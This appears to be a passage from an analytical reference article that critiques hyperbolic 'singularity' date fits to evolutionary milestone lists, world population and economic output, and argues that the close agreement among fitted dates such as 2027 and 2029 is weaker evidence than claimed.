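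Modis's judgment that nothing since 1995 qualifies as a milestone is no more objective than a list full of recent events. Still, he chose the milestones himself, so his failure to see the next ones arrive casts some doubt on the 2029 date.

### Why Panov's own date was 2004

Panov had fitted his list more than a decade before Korotayev did, and had found a singularity in 2004, not 2027. He used the constant-ratio idea directly. In his formula, milestone number n occurs at

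t = t* − T/αⁿ

where T is the length of the whole record, 4 billion years, and α is the factor by which the time remaining shrinks at each step. (It is 1/q in the derivation above.) Taking logarithms gives

log(t* − t) = log T − n log α

so the logarithm of the time remaining falls in a straight line as the milestone number rises. Panov looked for the t* that made the line straightest and got α = 2.67.

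Both methods describe the same ideal curve, so they would give the same date if every ratio were exactly 2.67. With real lists, the dates can differ because the methods measure misfit differently and use the last milestone differently.

Panov's method fits a line to the logarithm of the time remaining from each milestone to the singularity, including the 1991 milestone. With t* at 2027, 1991 has 36 years remaining, but the best line through all 20 events gives only about 21. With t* at 2004, it has 13 years remaining and the line gives 16, a much better match. Fitting his formula to the midpoints of his published ranges gives a t* of 2006, close to his result (calculations made for this reference). Korotayev's regression uses 1991 only as the end of the gap that began in 1950 and does not use the time from 1991 to the singularity. A 41-year gap starting in 1950 is consistent with 77 years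 remaining, and so with 2027.

Panov's line also depends on the numbering. If he had added one more event in the Paleozoic, every later milestone's number would have risen by one. The same addition to Korotayev's regression would split one ancient gap in two and leave the others unchanged.

The date also depends on the period the list covers. Korotayev's slides give 2064 for Panov's formula when the list starts from the Middle Paleolithic instead of the origin of life. That is 60 years later than the date for the whole list, even though the recent milestones and the method are the same. Removing the early events changes the slope of the line, which changes the estimated time between 1991 and the singularity.

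Other lists and methods have produced different dates. Sergey Grinchenko calculated a singularity date of 1981 from a separate series of evolutionary stages and regarded the years since as a slowdown. Harper mentions a model by Sergey Dobrolyubov with a singularity in 3930.

### Are recent events only easier to notice?

The usual objection to milestone lists is that people know more and care more about recent events, so they list more of them. The biologist PZ Myers, a critic of Kurzweil's chart, has complained that many of its early evolutionary events are arbitrary choices.

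The psychological version of the objection uses the Weber–Fechner law, which says that people notice a difference only when it is large enough relative to the things being compared. Someone can feel 100 grams added to a light parcel but not to a heavy suitcase. Applied to time, the law implies that a decade clearly separates two events of the twentieth century, while a million years in the Jurassic hardly registers. A compiler who perceives the past this way will spread events evenly over the logarithm of their age, with about as many between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 100 million and a billion. By the derivation above, those events will give a hyperbola with k = 1.

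In its simplest form, this explanation assumes that the compiler measures age from the present, so the curve should reach infinity in the year of writing, around 2000 for both lists. In the profile for Modis's list, 2000 has a relative likelihood of 0.07, which is mild evidence against that date. But people rarely recognize a milestone at once. If a compiler hesitates to include anything from the last few decades, the list will have a gap at the end and the fitted date will move into the future. A gap of about 30 years would give 2030. With this extra assumption, the explanation can account for the date as well as the exponent.

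Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series, but attributes the pattern in these two lists mainly to a real acceleration. Harper finds that the chapter clearly shows the pattern is real. Korotayev and LePoire are more cautious in *The Singularity in Big History*, their summary of the book. They acknowledge that human perception raises a question about whether the trends are real, and that their contributors' views range from expecting a technological singularity to seeing no pattern at all.

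The best independent evidence for Korotayev's view is world population, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of which events were important. He finds a correlation of 0.997 between population and the rates from Panov's list, and 0.992 for the technology list of Grinin and colleagues, from 8000 BCE to 1950. Fomin found that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 from each of Panov's milestones to the next, which is also about the factor by which the gaps between milestones shrank. This fits the argument that a larger population has more inventors.

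This makes a real acceleration in the human part of the list plausible, and few people would deny that technology changed faster in 1900 than in 900. It is weaker evidence that the lists measure the acceleration accurately. On ordinary scales, a correlation between two series that rise steeply at the end depends mostly on the last few points, and here those are the same recent gaps that determine the date. The population figures for earlier milestones are partly guesses. Human population also can't be used to check the gaps between the first cells, the first mammals and the first apes, which make up nearly all of the billions of years that the curve is meant to describe.

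Another way to approach the objection is to cut the lists off at an earlier year and see whether the date survives. The results are mixed (calculated for this reference):

| List | Date, t* | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil, complete | 2031 | 17 years |
| Modis–Kurzweil, ending in 1950 | 2005 | 23 years |
| Modis–Kurzweil, ending in 1900 | 2043 | 61 years |
| Panov, complete | 2028 | 17 years |
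| Panov, ending in 1950 | 2058 | 51 years |

In Korotayev's favor, all the dates are in the twenty-first century, and every shortened list gives a date within two standard errors of the complete list's date. The date does not simply move with the end of the list, as it would if the last one or two entries had produced the hyperbola by chance. But the shortened lists do not confirm 2029 or 2027. When cut off at 1950, the two lists give dates 53 years apart, and a standard error of 61 years allows almost any date from the early twentieth century to the twenty-second.

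Cutting off a modern list also fails to remove the bias that the cut is meant to test. Modis chose his events in about 2000, including the ones before 1900. If he spaced them evenly by the logarithm of their age as seen from 2000, a fit will still give a date near 2000 after the last two are deleted. A proper test needs lists that people wrote in 1900 or 1950. Those lists should give singularity dates soon after they were written if recency explains the pattern, or dates near 2030 if the acceleration is real.

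Korotayev mentions one calculation from that period, though he does not use it as a test. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams calculated when the acceleration of human history would reach its limit. One version of his calculation gave 1921, twelve years after he wrote, as the recency explanation would suggest, and the other gave 2025.

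## What agreement between fits can and cannot show

Each date from a milestone list is uncertain by decades, but two of them, 2029 and 2027, are close to the date from the 1960 population fit, and several authors treat this match as evidence. In principle, they are right to do so. Three unreliable estimates that agree are stronger evidence than any one of them, provided that they are independent and that no estimates with different dates have been left out.

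### The case for one law

Korotayev bases his argument on hyperbolic fits to three series. Modis's milestones give an exponent of 1.003 and a singularity date of 2029, Panov's give 1.01 and 2027, and world population gives 0.99 and 2026.87. Modis worked in Geneva and used only sources published in English. Panov worked in Moscow, and 27 of his 30 references are Russian works or Russian translations. Panov did not read Modis's article until Korotayev sent it to him in March 2018. Neither man had fitted the hyperbolic equation to his own list, and the population fit is more than forty years older than both lists, so nobody could have adjusted it to match them.

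Korotayev finds the exponents more impressive than the dates. He concludes that simple mathematical regularities have governed the growth of complexity on Earth for billions of years. He is more careful about the dates, and warns in a footnote against taking such similar values "too seriously" because they involve a lot of coincidence.

Other versions of the argument are less careful. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, writes that Australian, Russian and American researchers independently calculated a decisive branching point near the middle of this century. Korotayev checked an earlier statement of this claim and found that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, had not tried to calculate a singularity date, and that the American, Kurzweil, had not calculated one by any formal method. The Russian, Panov, gave a date of 2004.

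Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev apply this argument to artificial intelligence in *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025). They put the probability of artificial general intelligence by 2027–2029 close to one, because those dates "surprisingly coincide" with the evolutionary singularity. The forecast may well come true, but the fits are a poor reason to expect it, since they contain no data on AI and the latest entry in either list is from 1995.

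### A common date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette (2001) use more kinds of data in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the journal version of the study discussed earlier. They examine world population, world output and six stock indices, and conclude that population and the economy share a singularity in 2052 ± 10.

Their plain fit to population gave 2078, but they considered such fits too loose to locate a date. They therefore added an oscillation, which in the notation used here is

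y = A + C/(t* − t)^k × [1 + c cos(ω ln(t* − t) + φ)]

A is a constant (near zero for population), c is the height of the waves as a share of the curve, ω sets their frequency and φ their starting point. The curve is called log-periodic because the cosine depends on the logarithm of the time remaining, which makes the waves get closer together as t* approaches. With ω = 6.3, the best value for population, the time remaining shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 from one peak to the next, so peaks might come 270, 100 and 37 years before the singularity.

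Adding the oscillation cut the typical misfit from 0.111 to 0.030 billion people, a large improvement for three extra parameters, and moved the date to 2056. But the fitted wave peaks around 1950 and bottoms out around 1990 (calculated for this reference), so it slopes downward through the decades when population growth slowed. It can therefore account for a slowdown that would otherwise push the date later. A second solution, with a somewhat larger exponent, gave 2079.

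The "± 10" comes from repeating the fit with some points left out or added. Sorting those fits by the last year of data shows a pattern:

| Last year in the data | Singularity date, t* | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

The fitted date moves 28 years later as the data are extended by about 30 years. Johansen and Sornette set the 1970 result aside as a discrepancy, and the remaining dates, from 2043 to 2062, give their estimate of 2052 ± 10. That range mostly reflects the 19-year drift as the data grew, rather than uncertainty around a fixed date.

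For the Dow Jones index, they fitted a more elaborate log-periodic curve and kept only solutions whose parameters fell within ranges based largely on earlier work on market crashes. This ruled out all but five of the solutions, which gave 2053, 2046, 2067, 2009 and 2007. They preferred 2053, which fit best by a very small margin. They also note that its frequency, 6.5, is close to the 6.3 found for population. But they had kept only solutions with frequencies between 4.5 and 9, and the 2046 solution, with a frequency of 5.3, fits almost as well.

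For world output and four of the six stock indices, they fixed the date at 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating it, and judged that each gave a tolerable line. The common date therefore rests on two series, population and the Dow, and for each of these they chose one of several solutions.

In a late note, they cite an analysis by Nottale, Chaline and Grou of 14 periods of economic crisis since the Neolithic, which gave 2080 ± 30, and call its compatibility with their own date striking. But the central dates are 28 years apart, and many other dates would also fit within a 60-year interval.

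### Why coupled quantities would share a date

The theoretical part of Johansen and Sornette's case is stronger. They start from a standard growth model in which technology, A, and capital, K, feed each other. With a fixed population and with p, q and r as constants, the equations are

dA/dt = bA^p K^q

dK/dt = aA^(1 − r) K^r

If p and r are below 1, neither quantity can reach infinity while the other stays finite. But if p + q is greater than 1, the two together produce a singularity, and they must reach it on the same date. To find the exponents, substitute a hyperbola for each quantity and match the powers of the time remaining on both sides:

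k for technology = (1 + q − r)/((1 − r)(p + q − 1))

k for capital = k for technology − 1/(1 − r)

With p = 0.5, q = 1 and r = 1/3, for example, technology has an exponent of 5 and capital one of 3.5 (calculated for this reference). When the model lets population grow with technology, population joins them at the same date with an exponent of its own. (The published formula for that exponent lacks a factor of 1/(1 − r). With the factor restored it gives k = 1 for Kremer's model, as it should.)

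So if population and economic output drive each other, they should share a singularity date, but there is no general reason for them to share an exponent. This makes the theory a poor match for Korotayev's argument, which relies mostly on equal exponents. The theory predicts the same date for both series, but Korotayev's own fits give dates about 21 years apart.

### Agreement closer than the errors allow

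The dates from the two milestone lists have standard errors of about 17 years each, or 13 if one takes k and C as known. The difference between two such dates has a standard error of about 24 years. This makes it possible to work out how often the fitted dates would land within two years of each other (calculations made for this reference):

| Gap between the true dates | Chance of fitted dates within two years |
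|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| 20 years | 5% |
| 40 years | 2% |

A match this close would be unlikely even if both lists had the same true date. It favors a shared date over a 20-year gap by odds of only about 1.4 to 1. If the population fit, with its published error of 5.5 years, also had that same true date, the chance that all three fitted dates would fall within about two years of each other is below 1 percent.

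The fitted dates could be close by luck, because the series share some of their data, or because someone compared many dates and reported the close ones. None of this counts against a common law. But fitted dates of 2015 and 2040 would have surprised nobody, and they would have been equally good evidence for such a law.

### Separate sources, shared endings

Modis's and Panov's bibliographies are mostly about the early universe, fossils, apes and stone tools, but the singularity date, t*, hardly depends on events that old. The last two gaps in each list carry more than 90 percent of the information about t*, and the lists nearly coincide there. Both have an entry at 1950 and then a final entry, at 1995 for Modis and 1991 for Panov.

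If C is about 2, the time remaining at a milestone is twice the gap that follows it. The gap after 1950 is 45 years in one list and 41 in the other, which points to 2040 and 2032. Any event from the 1990s as the last milestone would give a date between 2030 and 2048 (calculations made for this reference), though the earlier gaps shift it somewhat. Two people writing around 2000 would therefore get similar dates if both thought of 1950 as one turning point and something in the 1990s as another. They did not need a common bibliography to do this, because they had lived through the 1990s.

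Panov's list may not be fully independent of the population series either. One of his references is a 1996 work by Kapitza, whom Korotayev cites for the hyperbolic growth of population. According to Johansen and Sornette, an article Kapitza published that year also argues that historical epochs shrink in a geometric series, the pattern that gives a milestone list an exponent of 1. Panov may have used the 1996 work for something else.

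The lists also have similar scale constants, 2.05 and 1.89, which is also easy to reproduce. Schmidhuber (2006), in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, matched the main chapters of human history to a scale on which each interval is half the previous one. Counting back from 2040, modern humans leave Africa about 41,000 years earlier, agriculture begins about 10,000 years earlier, and so on to the personal computer and the World Wide Web, 40 years earlier. He allows an error of roughly 10 percent on each date. A list that follows this scale exactly has k = 1 and C = 2, by the derivation for constant ratios.

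He then gives reasons to doubt his own list. He writes that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the singularity, so he may be noticing patterns that suit him. He also imagines a historian in 1525 for whom the great recent events are Western printing around 1444, the rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, the next would be 12, 6 and 3 years, and history would converge around 1540. That list also has k = 1 and C = 2, so two lists can match in both constants even when their singularities are five centuries apart.

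### Rates and levels

World population is a level, the number of people alive. A milestone rate is a number of events per year. The distinction affects what the exponent can show. If a level follows y = C/(t* − t)^k, the quantities derived from it have the following exponents:

| Quantity | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Level, y | k |
| Yearly increase, dy/dt | k + 1 |
| Percentage growth rate, (dy/dt)/y | 1 |

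The percentage growth rate is k/(t* − t), so its exponent is 1 whatever k is. For example, world output with k = 2 and population with k = 1 both have growth rates with an exponent of 1. An exponent of 1 in a growth rate therefore does not show what the exponent of the level is.

Korotayev recognizes part of this problem in an appendix. If each milestone adds one unit of complexity, he notes, the milestone rate describes how fast complexity grows. Complexity itself rises only as the logarithm of the time remaining, so it follows a different law from population. To connect the two, he uses a relation from Alexey Fomin, in which population is multiplied by the same factor, α, between each milestone and the next:

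N = cα^n

Here n is the number of milestones so far and c is a constant. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

dn/dt = (growth rate of N)/ln α = k/((t* − t) ln α)

Korotayev works this out for k = 1 and concludes that population and the milestone rate follow the same law and that this is not a coincidence. The general version, derived for this reference, shows that the milestone rate has an exponent of 1 for *any* k. If population had followed a curve with k = 2, the milestone rate would still have had an exponent of 1, and only its scale constant would have doubled. This is because Fomin's relation makes the milestone rate proportional to the relative growth rate of population, which is proportional to population size only when k = 1.

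Fomin's numbers do contain some evidence. If the time remaining shrinks by a factor of α between milestones, population should grow by a factor of α^k. The two factors are about equal, so k is near 1. But this measures the exponent of population at the dates of Panov's milestones, and it covers only the human part of the list.

Johansen and Sornette mix quantities in another way. They fit population directly, but for output and stock prices they fit the logarithm. They then compare the exponents they find for the stock indices, which are about −1 (their sign convention is the reverse of the one here), with Kremer's model. Kremer's exponent applies to population and output, not to their logarithms. In Johansen and Sornette's own coupled equations, output follows a hyperbola, so its logarithm does not.

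### The published dates

The table gives the main published dates for long-run series. It leaves out measures of AI progress.

| Date | Series | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | World population, 400–1900 | Taagepera |
| 1981 | Stages of evolution | Grinchenko |
| 2004 | Panov's milestones, Panov's method | Panov |
| 2005 | World output, 1–1973 | Korotayev |
| 2018 | Technology phases, observed only | Grinin and colleagues |
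| 2027 | World population, 1–1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues |
| 2027 | Panov's milestones, as rates | Korotayev |
| 2029 | Modis's milestones, as rates | Korotayev |
| 2030 | World population, 1700–2000 | Yakovenko |
| 2040 | Turning points in human history | Schmidhuber |
| 2047 | World output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Roodman |
| 2052 | World population and Dow Jones, with oscillations | Johansen and Sornette |
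| 2078 | World population, without oscillations | Johansen and Sornette |
| 2080 | Economic crises | Nottale and colleagues |
| 2106 | Technology phases, four of them forecast | Grinin and colleagues |
| 2175 | World population, random-growth model | Roodman |
| 3130 | World population, 10,000 BCE–1700 | Yakovenko |

Seven of these dates come from fits to world population, and they range from 1980 to 3130. These fits to the same quantity by different analysts disagree far more than the three fits to different quantities that are supposed to confirm each other. Korotayev wrote or co-wrote the work behind five of the dates, and those five range from 2005 to 2106.

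In a table like this, some dates would probably agree by chance. Fifteen of the dates fall between 1980 and 2106. If they were scattered at random over those 126 years, about three pairs would be expected to fall within two years of each other, and the chance of finding three dates that close together would be roughly one in four (calculations made for this reference). The actual dates are somewhat more clustered, with four between 2027 and 2030. But two of those four come from fits to world population, and the other two come from the lists that end alike.

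A different choice of method would have produced a different agreement. Panov's date of 2004 is within two years of the output date, which Korotayev mentions in a footnote, adding that Taagepera had found 2005 for world output as early as 1976. An analyst who preferred Panov's method could have reported that milestones and output converge on 2004–2005 and treated 2027 as the outlier. Henry Adams's two dates, 1921 and 2025, are a smaller example of how agreement depends on which date is chosen. Korotayev remarks that the second is not far from 2027, but the first is more than a century before 2027.

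People can favor matching dates without being dishonest. They notice the matches, write about them and put the other dates in footnotes, and later authors cite only the matches.

### One law, one cause or one habit

Suppose that several fits agree by more than chance. There are still different reasons why they might.

A shared law would mean that separate systems obey the same equation. Korotayev makes this claim, since his curve covers the first cells and the first mammals as well as the steam engine. This is the most interesting possibility and needs the most evidence, because human population cannot have influenced the events that came before humans.

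A more ordinary reason for fits to agree is that their data share a cause. More people produce more goods, so output accelerates when population does. Yakovenko links population and atmospheric carbon dioxide with coupled equations. If the extra carbon dioxide is always proportional to the number of extra people, as it was between 1700 and 2000, then a hyperbola fitted to it must have the same t* as one fitted to population. The carbon dioxide fit looks like confirmation but adds no evidence for that date. Fits to ancient output have a similar problem, because economists estimate ancient output largely from ancient population.

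Coupled series can also diverge, as population and carbon dioxide did in the mid-1960s according to *Human population and atmospheric carbon dioxide growth dynamics*. A shared cause therefore justifies expecting similar dates only while the series remain coupled.

The remaining possibility is that the pattern comes from a shared way of selecting and processing the data. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) shows how this can happen. Modis assembled 128 milestones from three older lists, a list of 25 that ChatGPT produced and he edited, and suggestions from four scientists who had first seen his list. He sorted the events into time bins that widen geometrically into the past, and used the peaks of the resulting clusters as the dates of 14 main milestones. These bins have equal widths on a logarithmic scale, so the peaks tend to be evenly spaced on that scale, which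 is enough to produce an exponent of 1.

The contributors were not independent either. The four scientists were adding to a list they could see, and ChatGPT was trained on the same histories that people read. Modis calculates an error for each date from the spread of its cluster, but does not estimate systematic errors of this sort.

Modis himself fits a bell-shaped curve to these milestones and finds no singularity. The curve fits well, with an R² of about 0.98. With AI as the milestone for 2023, he expects the next one around 2050–2052, another around 2085–2092 and longer gaps after that. So part of the agreement between the two milestone lists comes from fitting a hyperbola to both.

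Biologists face a similar problem. In many kinds of data, evolution appears to run faster over short periods than over long ones, and some researchers have taken this as a sign that new theory is needed. O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, point out that a rate is an amount of change divided by a time. If the amount is partly measurement error, which does not shrink with the interval, plotting the rate against the interval produces a hyperbola. If the amount is constant, the slope on a log-log plot is exactly −1.

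The amount is constant in a milestone list because every gap contains one milestone. The slope is not strictly forced, because the horizontal axis shows the time remaining rather than the gap. But in the fitted lists, a gap makes up more than half of the time remaining when it begins (calculated for this reference), so largely the same number appears on both axes.

### How to test an agreement

The first step is to choose and write down the series, the span of years and the method before looking at any singularity dates. Korotayev did part of this well when he chose between two charts in Kurzweil's book. He found one a bit more convincing but analyzed the other, which was based on Modis's list, because only that one had traceable dates. That reason didn't depend on the result. For Panov's list, a singularity date from a different method had already been published, and a plan fixed in advance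 would have settled which of the two dates counted.

Next, fit the series twice, once with a separate date for each and once with a single date for all of them, leaving the other parameters free. If S is a series' sum of squared misfits with its own date, S′ the sum with the common date and n its number of observations, then

R = (S/S′)^(n/2), multiplied together over all the series

R is the relative likelihood used earlier for a single date. When R is close to 1, requiring a common date barely worsens the fit. For two series, a value below about 0.15 is a reason to reject the common date.

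For the two milestone lists, whose refitted dates are 2031 and 2028, R is about 0.99. The test was easy to pass, though, because with standard errors of 17 years the dates could have been up to 47 years apart without failing. Roodman's fits allow a sharper comparison because he applied one method to both output and population. The dates are 2047 ± 8 for output and 2175 ± 48 for population, and R is about 0.03 (all calculated for this reference, treating the errors as independent and bell-shaped). The two quantities with the best reason to share a date fail the test, mainly because birth rates fell while output kept growing.

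The next test is to remove whatever the series have in common and repeat the fits. Without the entries for 1950 and the 1990s, Modis's list gives a date of 2043, with a standard error of 61 years. Panov's last gap would begin in 1500, and a typical misfit of 20 percent in that gap alone corresponds to about a century. The remaining entries constrain the date too weakly to show whether the series share one.

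The last check is to run the same method on artificial lists that follow no law. This can be modeled on a test by O'Meara and Beaulieu, who shuffled the amounts of evolutionary change at random among the time intervals, which destroys any real relation between the two, and refitted their equation. In their largest data set, with 5,886 observations, the equation explained 86.9 percent of the variation in the real data and an average of 85.6 percent in the shuffled data. The difference was statistically significant, but almost all of the pattern appeared even without a real relation.

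Shuffling does not work for milestones, because every gap contains exactly one milestone. An analyst can instead scatter the same number of events at random, evenly along the logarithm of their age, leave out the most recent few decades (as a cautious compiler would) and fit the hyperbola. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often two such lists match as closely as the real ones. A simple case shows why close matches might be common. If two compilers, one writing in 2000 and the other in 2003, space their events perfectly evenly on this logarithmic scale, both lists give k = 1 and an R² of 1, and the singularity dates are only three years apart because the compilers worked three years apart.

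Evidence for a common law would look quite different from the present result. Several people would independently compile lists of milestones under a written rule for what counts as one, and some lists would date from other periods, such as 1900 or 1950. Each list would fix its own date to within perhaps ten years. A single date would fit all the lists nearly as well as separate dates. Artificial lists would rarely agree as closely, and the date would not depend on when the lists were written. An analyst who included population would compare its percentage growth rate, not its size, with the milestone rates, using only the years before growth slowed in the 1960s.
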